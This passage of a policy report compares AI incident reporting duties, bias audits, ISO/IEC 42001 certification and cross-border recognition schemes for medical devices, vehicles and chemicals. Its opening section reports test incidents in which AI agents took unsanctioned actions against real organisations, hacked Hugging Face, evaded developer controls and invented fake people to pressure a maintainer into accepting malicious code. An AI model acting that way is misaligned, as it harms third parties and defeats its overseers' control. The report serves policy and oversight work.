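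The third case came from a government. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes tests in which AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. Unlike OpenAI's models, these agents had internet access from the start. The institute found no resulting harm.

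People outside government seem to have learned of these events through ordinary security practice:

- Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, made it public on 16 July and, as The Record reports, complained to law enforcement before OpenAI gave its account on 21 July.
- OpenAI worked with Hugging Face and told the maker of the software that its models had exploited. It also undertook to notify the owners of other accounts the models had used.
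- The UK institute informed GitHub, where most of the activity took place, and contacted the other affected parties.

At a California state hearing on 10 August, an official from the emergency office testified that the OpenAI attack "did not meet the threshold" for the state's reporting duty, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. It is less clear whether the deception category applied, because the models did get around their developer's controls. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the breach was reportable under the state laws. The office might still learn of such an event through large developers' confidential summaries of internal risks. New York's reporting duty, which will use the same definition, had not yet begun.

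The EU Code, which both developers have signed, fits the event better, because a break-in at another company looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). If OpenAI had known of its models' involvement by 13 July, the Code's five-day limit would have expired on 18 July, three days before the public announcement, and California's 15-day limit on 28 July.

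Each of these reporting deadlines starts only when the company learns of the incident. Anthropic's incidents took place between April and July, according to an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), but the company found them in a later review of its test transcripts. A developer that never reads its transcripts could overlook such incidents without missing a deadline, so a reporting duty depends on a separate duty to monitor.

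The UK institute had no such duty, because the laws in the table apply to companies that build or supply AI. Anthropic and OpenAI might have had to report what their models did there, but only if the incident met one of the definitions.

### The inquiries and the research exemption

The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, two days before it gained its enforcement powers, Reuters reported (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU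 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the main legal difficulty, which is whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that it does not cover either incident, because both happened during tests.

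The Act's exemption may not cover these incidents, for two reasons. First, it does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the attack hit a real company, although neither developer meant to run a real-world test. Second, the case for exemption seems weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI distinguishes from the unreleased prototype. Once a model is on the market, its provider must assess its systemic risks, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment.

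The lawyers' argument is strongest for the prototype, the most capable model involved, because OpenAI has stated that it never intended to release it. If the argument succeeds, a company could avoid the EU's reporting duty for its most dangerous systems by keeping them in-house.

In the United States, the August hearing exposed the gap in California's law but did not close it. OpenAI, which once opposed the law, has since called on the state to toughen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

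### One event and one form

Suppose on Monday 10 January 2028 a large developer learns of a fault in its newest model. A French firm has built the model into software that ranks emergency calls. The software went on sale in late December 2027 and is used in Lyon, Sacramento and Albany. Since an update on 7 January, it has ranked some calls about strokes too low. A man in Lyon died while waiting for an ambulance. In the other two cities, dispatchers noticed the mistakes in time.

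Ranking emergency calls is a listed high-risk use in the EU, so the French firm must report the death to the national authority within ten days. The developer must report its model's involvement to the EU's AI Office, also within ten days under the Code. If both companies learned of the death on 10 January, both reports are due by 20 January.

California and New York would receive no report, because one death is far below their threshold for a catastrophe and the model ranked calls badly but did not escape human control. SB 53 would not entitle California's emergency office to a report about the emergency line in Sacramento.

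If the model had also hidden its errors from the developer's monitoring, New York and California might require a report, provided this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The report would be due within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. If nobody had died, the EU's definition of a serious incident might not cover the event.

One form could still serve all of these regulators. It would use the OECD's criteria and add what the EU and California require:

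| Part | Entry | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Stroke calls ranked too low from 7 to 10 January 2028 in Lyon, Sacramento and Albany | All; the date is optional for the OECD but required in California |
| Which system | Name and version of the dispatch software and of the model; dispatchers can overrule it | EU |
| Who was harmed | One death in Lyon (serious incident); no known harm in Sacramento or Albany (hazard) | All |
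| What was done | Earlier version restored on 10 January; review of past calls under way; root cause not yet known | EU |
| Legal triggers | EU: death. California and New York: none identified. Internal use of the model: no | Each regulator reads its own line |
| Next update | 17 February, four weeks after the first report | EU Code |
| Confidential annex | Logs, steps to reproduce the fault, names of those affected | Only regulators investigating the case |

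The companies would send the form by 20 January, the earliest deadline that applies. They could also send a copy to the American offices, even where they have no duty to report, and those offices would then learn of two near misses that neither state's law covers. Each government would apply its own definition of "serious" to the same facts, so governments would not have to agree on one.

No regulator has to accept an incident form written for another regulator. California comes closest to requiring this. Its emergency office may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's own, and developers could then follow the federal rule instead. The law does not allow this for foreign rules, and amending it to do so would be a small step towards mutual recognition.

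### Liability and useful detail for attackers

Companies can reasonably object that a frank report could become evidence against them in court, and that a description of how an AI agent broke into a network could help future attackers. A strict duty to report might also discourage companies from looking for incidents, since the time limit for reporting starts only when they find one.

Under international aviation rules, investigators examine accidents and serious near misses to prevent a repeat, not to assign blame. In the United States, pilots can also report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which removes names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. India's AI guidelines take a similar approach, with a national incident database where reporting carries no threat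 of penalty.

Security researchers normally handle the second problem by telling the maker of faulty software first and publishing details only after a fix is available. OpenAI likewise told the software's maker about the flaw its models had exploited. The confidential annex in the form above would serve the same purpose.

These precedents don't fit AI perfectly. Thousands of airline pilots can report anonymously, but there are so few frontier developers that a report without a name would often still identify the company. Confidentiality would therefore have to come from limits on who may read the report and how they may use it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats the purpose of a reporting system as one of its basic design choices. That choice matters here because a regulator needs candid reports to learn from incidents but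 proof to punish companies. A law could bar the use of the report itself in court, let victims sue on other evidence, and fine companies only for failing to report.

Complete secrecy would also leave other developers unwarned. Anthropic cited OpenAI's announcement when it published its own findings, and encouraged other developers to review their tests too. A confidential filing in Sacramento or Brussels would not have alerted them. A short public notice within days, without technical details, would warn other developers and possible victims, while only regulators would see the full report.

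## Auditing AI today: New York City's bias audits and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

An audit brings in an examiner who may find a fault before it hurts anyone, whereas an incident report is usually a company's own account of something that has already gone wrong.

Suppose a regulator in Toronto receives a New York audit of a CV-ranking tool. To rely on it, the regulator would need to know which version and use of the tool the auditor examined and which criteria the auditor applied. The auditor must have had access to enough evidence, be independent of the companies involved, and know how to test such a tool. The finding must also be definite enough to support a decision. The audits New York City requires and the certificates companies obtain under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 each meet only some of these conditions.

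### The impact ratio

Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), employers may use certain automated tools to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

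The central figure in these audits is the impact ratio. For each group, the auditor divides the number of people the tool selected by the number who applied. The auditor then divides this selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. The city's rule includes an example with 2,571 applicants in 14 groups, four of which appear here:

| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
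|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.876 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. New York's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with it, although the figure might lead to a lawsuit under other discrimination laws.

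In the city's example, the only ratio below 0.8 is for a group of 17 women. If the tool had selected one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90. They also make up less than 2 percent of the applicants, so the auditor may leave their ratio out.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can miss differences in who gets an interview. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate.

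### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. Of these, 53 percent contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison, so more than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which the city's formula rules out. Outsiders may therefore be unable to compare results even when the formula is a single division.

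Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. The city's example leaves out 250 such people. If all of them were Black, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.51 if the tool had rejected them all, and rise to 1.27 if it had selected them all. Neither extreme is likely, but even when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, 28 percent of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.8.

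The law also lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for not distinguishing combined ratios from ratios for each position. For example, a tool might select 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for engineering jobs, but 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for office jobs. In the combined data, the tool selects 80 out of 200 applicants of each sex, a perfect ratio of 1, although the ratio for each type of job is 0.6.

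Auditors may use test data if there is too little real data, but a few used test data that revealed nothing about the tool. One audit used randomly generated applicant scores. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely let auditors decide how to gain access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules bar auditors who helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but they set no professional qualifications.

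### Employers decide whether the law applies

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same CV-ranking tool. The first gives the tool's score 40 percent of the weight, and a written test and a recruiter's opinion 30 percent each, so the tool needs an audit. The second gives the score and the recruiter's opinion 40 percent each and the test 20 percent, so the tool does not need an audit, even though it has the same faults. Nobody outside the second company can see the weights.

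The study calls this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a breach. The employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might be hiding a bad result. Employers also have a financial reason to stay silent. The study puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio could help candidates or federal regulators bring a much larger discrimination case.

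Nearly all the ratios the students found were above 0.8, but employers with worse results had more reason to publish nothing. The published audits can't show how common biased hiring tools are in New York, or whether the law has reduced discrimination.

### The Comptroller's review

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. Enforcement relied on complaints, but three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). That department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

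Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published audits. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits.) The department had therefore checked only employers that at least tried to comply, and missed those that had published nothing.

The city fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. But, citing limited resources, it declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint. The main gap remains, because a candidate who receives no notice usually cannot know there is anything to complain about.

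The department now has a larger budget, more staff and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

Connecticut borrowed from New York's law but left out the audit requirement. From October 2027, employers there must tell candidates about a tool's purpose and data but need not test it for bias, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Courts may still consider such testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers some reason to do it.

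### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate examines

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its work. To get a certificate, a company must, among other things, assess the risks of its AI, consider the effects on people and society, conduct internal audits and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any of them out.

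The company then hires a certification body. Its auditors first read the documents to see whether the company is ready. Later they interview staff and sample records to check whether people follow the written procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check every year.

National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, assess whether certifiers are competent and impartial under a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers that work on AI, including what their auditors must know about the technology and how to calculate the time an audit needs. New York's law has no equivalent check on auditors. But ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers can operate without accreditation, so a foreign regulator would have to check who issued a certificate as well as what it covers.

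A certificate provides little information about how a particular model behaves. Suppose two certified companies sell CV-ranking tools, one with an impact ratio of 0.95 and the other with 0.65. Both tested their tools, recorded the results and had a manager review them. The second company's manager decided that 0.65 was acceptable for a tool that only suggests candidates. An auditor might question that decision, but the standard sets no minimum ratio.

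In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for ISO/IEC 27001, an older information security standard. The standard governs how a company manages security, whereas AI rules also need evidence of what a deployed model does. A model can behave differently when given new data or an unfamiliar prompt, even if the company's procedures haven't changed.

A company's process for managing AI still matters because a test describes only one version of a model, which the developer may replace within weeks. A company with sound routines is more likely to test the next version too. A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that a supplier can manage AI, but it doesn't prove that the product is fair or safe. Buyers should also read the scope printed on the certificate, because a company can have one department certified and build the product in another.

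### The EU's conformity assessment

The EU's AI Act applies to the product. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security. For hiring tools and most other high-risk uses listed in the Act, providers carry out this conformity assessment themselves. They prepare a technical file, sign a declaration that the system complies, and keep both for the authorities. Outside bodies take part mainly in assessing some biometric systems, and products such as medical devices where other EU law already requires an outside body.

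New York City requires an outside auditor for hiring tools that the EU lets providers assess themselves. But the EU assessment covers far more than bias, and the provider is legally responsible for the result.

| Condition | New York bias audit | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | EU assessment of a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One tool, possibly with other employers' data | The part of the organisation named on the certificate | One system and its intended purpose |
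| Criteria | A formula without a limit | Requirements for management processes | Legal requirements for the system |
| Evidence | Selection or scoring data | Documents, interviews and sampled records | The provider's technical file |
| Examiner | Independent, with no set qualifications | Independent, with competence rules for accredited certifiers | The provider |
| Finding | Public table of ratios | Certificate, usually with a private report | Signed declaration of compliance |

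The EU's legal requirements are broad. For instance, a system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards are meant to turn such requirements into something a company can test. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

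Work on the standards is late, which is one reason the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. A draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment only in October 2025, about nine months before those duties were originally due to begin.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not fill the gap, and a certificate creates no presumption that a product complies with the Act. Under the standard, an organisation largely sets its own objectives and decides which risks it will accept, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights whatever the company's objectives are. A certified company can reuse many of its records in Europe, but it still has to assess each high-risk system.

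### Mappings between standards

A company that follows several frameworks can use a crosswalk, a table that pairs each requirement in one framework with the closest requirement in another. In October 2023, Singapore and NIST published a crosswalk between AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, and NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Other crosswalks connect each of these frameworks with ISO/IEC 42001.

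The ISO and NIST documents closely match on impact assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and society. The NIST framework likewise calls for organisations to describe the effects on individuals, groups, communities and society, so one well-written assessment of a CV-ranking tool could serve both.

AI Verify and ISO/IEC 42001 do not match as closely on fairness testing. AI Verify includes software that runs a model on test data and calculates how its results differ between groups. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to plan and document how it checks its systems, but lets the company choose the tests. A company could use its AI Verify results to support an ISO audit, but an ISO certificate could not replace the AI Verify test because it contains no fairness figures.

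A table that only links the two requirements would hide this difference. A more useful mapping would show which requirement's evidence can also be used for the other, and what evidence is missing in the reverse case.

### Audits of frontier developers

Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028, and there are similar plans in Congress and the White House. Until now, these developers have mostly described their own safety work.

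Independence will be hard to achieve in such a small market. An auditing firm with four equal-paying clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left. A regulator could reduce the pressure to please clients by choosing the auditor or paying it from a levy on all developers. Skilled auditors will also be scarce, and many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

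The criteria are just as important. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own safety framework is, like an ISO certifier, applying limits the company chose. From such an audit, a second authority could learn that the developer had kept its promises, but not whether those promises were adequate.

A safety case might produce a more useful finding. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already use this kind of structured argument, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to AI. The developer makes a specific claim, such as that a model cannot help a novice attack a power grid, then supplies evidence and argues that it supports the claim. The evidence might come from trials in which novices attempted parts of such an attack with and without the model. An auditor can then challenge the claim, the evidence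 or the argument. For instance, the novices may have had too little time, or the tasks may have been easier than a real attack.

Under the proposal, government bodies or accredited third parties would validate safety cases, and a registry would store the approved versions for other agencies. A second authority would then have a clear statement of what the finding covers, the reasoning behind it and a record of the evidence. But much of the evidence on dangerous abilities would be too sensitive to share widely, so some authorities would have to trust the validator.

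Lee and colleagues also warn that many AI applications depend on models that another company maintains and may update without notice. A hospital could have an approved safety case for a system that has changed since the auditor examined it. Any approval should therefore name the model version and lapse after a significant change.

### Machine-readable records

Software could at least detect a version change if the records were in a standard format. Wasi and colleagues propose an "AI risk manifest", a structured file that accompanies a system and lists information on bias, energy use and the origin of its data. They base it on the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components. Such lists spread through a US executive order and government purchasing requirements, not through a treaty.

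Companies could use the same file format and still report numbers that are not comparable, because the proposal would require at least one overall measure of fairness and one for subgroups but let companies choose which. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants are qualified for a job, and a tool selects exactly those 100 people. Equalised odds, which compares how the tool treats equally qualified people, would show no bias. The impact ratio for women would be 0.67, well below four fifths. One company could correctly report the first measure for this tool, and another could correctly report the second.

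*Pramana* (2026) proposes more detailed records for each candidate, showing what a system claimed about the person and which source it checked. An auditor could then examine individual decisions without reconstructing them from old logs, and a rejected applicant would have something specific to dispute. Somebody independent would still have to check the records, and they would contain a great deal of personal information.

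New York could start with simpler steps. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file their audits with the enforcing agency in a machine-readable format, including the tool's version number, and that the agency publish all the audits in one place and keep the old ones. The city could also require employers that use a hiring tool but consider it outside the law to file a short statement of how much weight they give its output. The agency now finds only a missing web page in these cases, and the statement would give it a claim to check.

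## Audits several regulators accept: medical devices and automated vehicles

Canada's health regulator routinely relies on audits of American medical device factories that its own staff have never visited. Governments do not yet rely on AI bias audits or ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in this way. Regulators of vehicles and chemicals also accept each other's safety evidence, and in June 2026 the vehicle regulators adopted rules for driverless cars, which depend on AI.

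### One factory audit for five regulators

Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), which started as a pilot in 2014 and became permanent in 2017. An insulin pump maker that sells in all five countries can hire one auditing firm to examine its factory once for all five regulators.

The manufacturer chooses and pays the auditor, so MDSAP has the same conflict of interest as most AI audits. The regulators counter this by supervising the auditors. Before they recognise a firm, they review its procedures, inspect its offices and watch its staff audit a factory. They repeat these checks regularly and can withdraw recognition. All five regulators use the same criteria, which come from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators. More than a dozen firms have qualified.

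One audit can cover five sets of rules because they overlap so much. All five countries' requirements for factories resemble ISO 13485, an international standard for managing quality in medical device companies, and the American regulation has incorporated the standard since February 2026. The auditor checks the factory against the standard, then checks whatever else each country requires. For example, the auditor looks only once at how the pump maker handles complaints, but checks that it can report a death to Canada within 10 days and to the United States within 30. The maker can leave out countries where it does not sell. Shorter audits follow in each of the next two years, and then the cycle starts again.

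Auditors must also grade every fault in the same way, using a method that the forum's predecessor published in 2012:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Fault in a process that affects the device indirectly, such as staff training | 1 |
| Fault in a process that affects it directly, such as design or purchasing | 3 |
| The company failed the same requirement at a recent audit | +1 |
| The company has no written procedure | +1 |
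| Faulty devices have left the factory | +1 |

The total cannot exceed 5. Suppose the pump maker has no written procedure for checking the motors it buys. Purchasing affects the device directly, so the fault starts at 3, and the missing procedure raises it to 4. If pumps with bad motors have already reached customers, the grade is 5. The maker has 15 days to submit a plan for fixing the fault. After one grade 5, or more than two grade 4s, the auditor must also alert the regulators within five working days.

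The regulators use the reports in different ways. Canada requires an MDSAP certificate before it licenses any device above the lowest risk class. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a report in place of its routine inspections, but still inspects a factory when it suspects a problem. Australia, Brazil and Japan treat the reports as evidence in their approval procedures and can skip or shorten their own inspections. None of the five has to approve the pump just because another country did.

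A few hundred manufacturing sites had joined by the end of the pilot, and several thousand take part now. Much of the increase is probably because of Canada. Since January 2019 it has accepted only MDSAP audits for the devices it licenses, so companies have had to join to sell them there. The EU is only an observer, but it lets the private bodies that certify devices for its market take MDSAP reports into account.

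If a company sells software that finds tumours in X-rays, the audit examines how the company designs, changes and monitors the software, but does not measure how many tumours the software misses. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same limitation. But medical regulators also review most higher-risk products before sale, so they don't rely on the audit alone.

### Guidance on machine learning in devices

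The IMDRF, whose members include China and the EU as well as the five MDSAP countries, has also tried to align what regulators expect of the product itself. In January 2025 it published *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, which contains ten principles. For instance, developers should keep test data separate from training data, test on patients like those the software is intended for, measure how well the clinician and the software perform together, and monitor the software once it is in use. A 2022 IMDRF document defines the main terms.

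The guidance sets out which questions a regulator should ask, and a company can organise its evidence around them. It sets no minimum accuracy or number of test patients, and no regulator has to accept another's conclusion. For example, an app might detect 95 percent of skin cancers in patients at a Tokyo hospital. Regulators in Japan and Brazil would both ask whether the test patients resembled the app's future users. The Japanese regulator could reasonably conclude that they did, but the Brazilian regulator would have to consider that many Brazilians have darker skin than anyone in the test, and might ask for another study.

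Software updates are a harder problem, because an approval covers only the version the regulator reviewed. In 2023 the American, Canadian and British regulators published joint principles for change plans, in which a developer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what results it will accept. If the regulator approves the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. This works when the developer can predict the changes, such as retraining the skin cancer app on more photographs.

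### Two agreements on vehicles

Vehicle regulators have gone further than medical ones. Under a 1958 UN agreement, when a national authority examines and approves a type of vehicle or part, the other parties that apply the same UN regulation accept the approval. The 62 parties include Japan, the United Kingdom and most of Europe. The United States, Canada and China have instead joined a 1998 agreement, under which countries agree on technical rules but do not recognise each other's approvals. That suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly intervenes after vehicles are sold.

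On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted the same technical requirements for automated driving systems under both agreements:

| | UN Regulation No. 185 (1958 agreement) | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (1998 agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Unanimous among the parties that voted | 12 parties in favour, 3 abstentions |
| Position in December 2026 | Not yet in force | In the UN's register of global rules |
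| Next step | Enters into force around 30 January 2027 unless too many parties object | Each party decides how to use it in its own law |
| Effect of one country's approval | Other parties applying the regulation accept it | None |

The official session report, reproduced on the tracking website GlobalAutoRegs (*ADS*, 2026), lists China, the EU, Japan, Russia and the United States among the 12. Few other binding or semi-binding texts on AI have the support of all five.

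The formal notice of Regulation No. 185 that the United Nations (2026) sent to the parties is dated 30 July and gives them six months to object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that the rules would enter into force within about a month, which was wrong for this regulation. More than a fifth of the parties, or 13 of the 62, would have to object to stop it. A country can also agree to the regulation but choose not to apply it from the first day. An official of the forum's working group told AFP, in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, that a few manufacturers were already "in the starting blocks".

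Under the 1998 agreement, each party is expected to begin the process of bringing the rules into national law, or explain in writing why it cannot, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The first responses differ. China is writing mandatory standards that build on the global text and add more detailed requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). NHTSA is updating voluntary guidance and plans to take comments until July 2027. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. The same text may therefore become a condition of approval in Germany, a mandatory standard in China and voluntary guidance in the United States.

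### What a carmaker has to show

A company that wants approval for a robotaxi in Hamburg first defines the conditions in which the car will drive itself, which engineers call the operational design domain. These might be mapped streets with a speed limit of 50 km/h, by day or night, but not in snow.

The company then argues in a safety case that the car poses no unreasonable risk within those conditions. It divides this claim into smaller ones, for example that the car will brake in time if a child steps out from behind a parked van. It supports each one with evidence from simulations, a test track and real roads. The authority can question the argument, ask for a demonstration or require more tests.

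Real driving alone could not supply enough evidence of safety. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to establish with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher. China and the United States together had about 8,000 robotaxis in 2025, and a new design starts with far fewer. Companies make up the shortfall with simulation, so the rules also require them to show that their simulators are credible, for instance by comparing simulated braking distances with measured ones.

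Manufacturers must also run a safety management system that covers the car from development to the end of its life, with regular internal and external audits. After approval, they must monitor the cars in use and report what goes wrong. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, describes three levels of reporting in the draft: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant events, and periodic reports on trends. Each car also records safety data in a standard format, so investigators do not depend on the manufacturer's account of a crash.

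### Approval without a pass mark

The UN rules have few fixed limits. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. The overall standard is that the system must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports accepts this as a general idea but wants objective criteria for measuring it. It also warns that, without independent review, a safety case could become just the manufacturer's statement that its product is safe.

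The warning applies mainly to the United States, because elsewhere an approval authority reviews the case. But flexible criteria create a different problem under the 1958 agreement, because a manufacturer could apply to the authority it expected to be most lenient and the other countries would have to accept that authority's judgement. Switzerland asked whether authorities that receive an approval would have the same powers as the one that grants it, and the United Kingdom's representative replied that the provision covered only the granting authority. A receiving country therefore depends heavily on another country's review, although it can still decide through its traffic law whether driverless cars may operate on its streets.

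The forum is trying to make those reviews more consistent. A guidance document on how to apply both sets of rules went to its November session, and it has set up regular workshops where authorities can compare their interpretations, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

Proposals from October 2026 show how much remains to be done (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The United Kingdom pointed out that the definition of a "critical occurrence" is logically inconsistent and that some requirements have no instructions for assessing them. The European Commission proposed harmonising safety management audits and having countries recognise each other's audit certificates. It also wants measurable criteria for the events manufacturers must report.

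The Commission has tested possible early warning signs on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A regulator that tracked such a measure across a fleet might notice a bad software update before anyone died.

Japan raised a problem closer to those of general-purpose AI. Some newer cars use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from recognising a cyclist to turning the wheel. When such a model makes a mistake, investigators may be unable to reproduce it or find its cause. A safety case that divides driving into separate functions is also harder to write, because the software isn't divided that way. Japan proposed identifying the issues first and considering special requirements later.

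### Chemical safety data

Chemicals are a simpler example. A 1981 OECD decision requires every participating country to accept test data on a substance if the laboratory used the OECD's methods and followed its principles of good laboratory practice. A pesticide maker can run a toxicity test once in India and submit the results in Europe, Japan and the United States. National inspectors check the laboratories, and teams from other countries periodically check the inspectors. India, Brazil, South Africa and several other countries outside the OECD take part on equal terms.

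In *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019), the OECD estimated that the system saved governments and industry €309 million a year, net of its running costs. It also spares many laboratory animals, because companies do not have to repeat the tests.

Countries accept the data but draw their own conclusions from it, so two governments can read the same toxicity study and disagree about whether farmers may use the pesticide.

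| | Medical devices (MDSAP) | Vehicles (1958 agreement) | Chemicals (OECD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What regulators accept | An audit of the manufacturer | Approval of a vehicle type | Laboratory data |
| Common method | ISO 13485, plus national additions | UN regulations | OECD test guidelines |
| Who checks the examiner | The five regulators together | The examiner's own government | National inspectors, reviewed by other countries |
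| What each country still decides | Whether to allow the device | Whether driverless cars may use its roads | Whether to allow the chemical |
| Why companies take part | Fewer inspections, and access to Canada | One approval for many markets | No repeated tests |

### Would this work for general-purpose AI?

All three systems deal with products that have defined limits on their use. The auditor knows what an insulin pump is for, and a robotaxi is approved only for its mapped streets. A general-purpose model can write poems, screen job applicants and look for weaknesses in a hospital's network, and its developer may not know about most of its uses. An audit could not establish that such a model is safe in general, but it could examine a safety case for one version with particular tools and safeguards. Those limits would serve the same purpose as a robotaxi's operational design domain.

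The United Kingdom's October papers discuss approving a driving system as a separate unit, as regulators already do with tyres and lights, so that several carmakers could use it without repeating the whole assessment. This idea could help with general-purpose models, which are also components of many products. The papers warn that the requirements may be hard to divide, that a supplier may withhold information from the carmaker, and that it may be unclear who is legally responsible. A bank that builds a loan adviser on another company's model has the same three problems, and it has even less control over the model's behaviour than a carmaker has over a supplier's software.

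Frequent updates make the boundary harder to maintain. The Netherlands has proposed an audited AI management system for vehicle makers, partly aligned with ISO/IEC 42001, so that authorities would not have to approve every new version of a model (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). This would be practical for small changes, but the authority would still need test results for important ones, such as an update that might affect how well the car detects cyclists.

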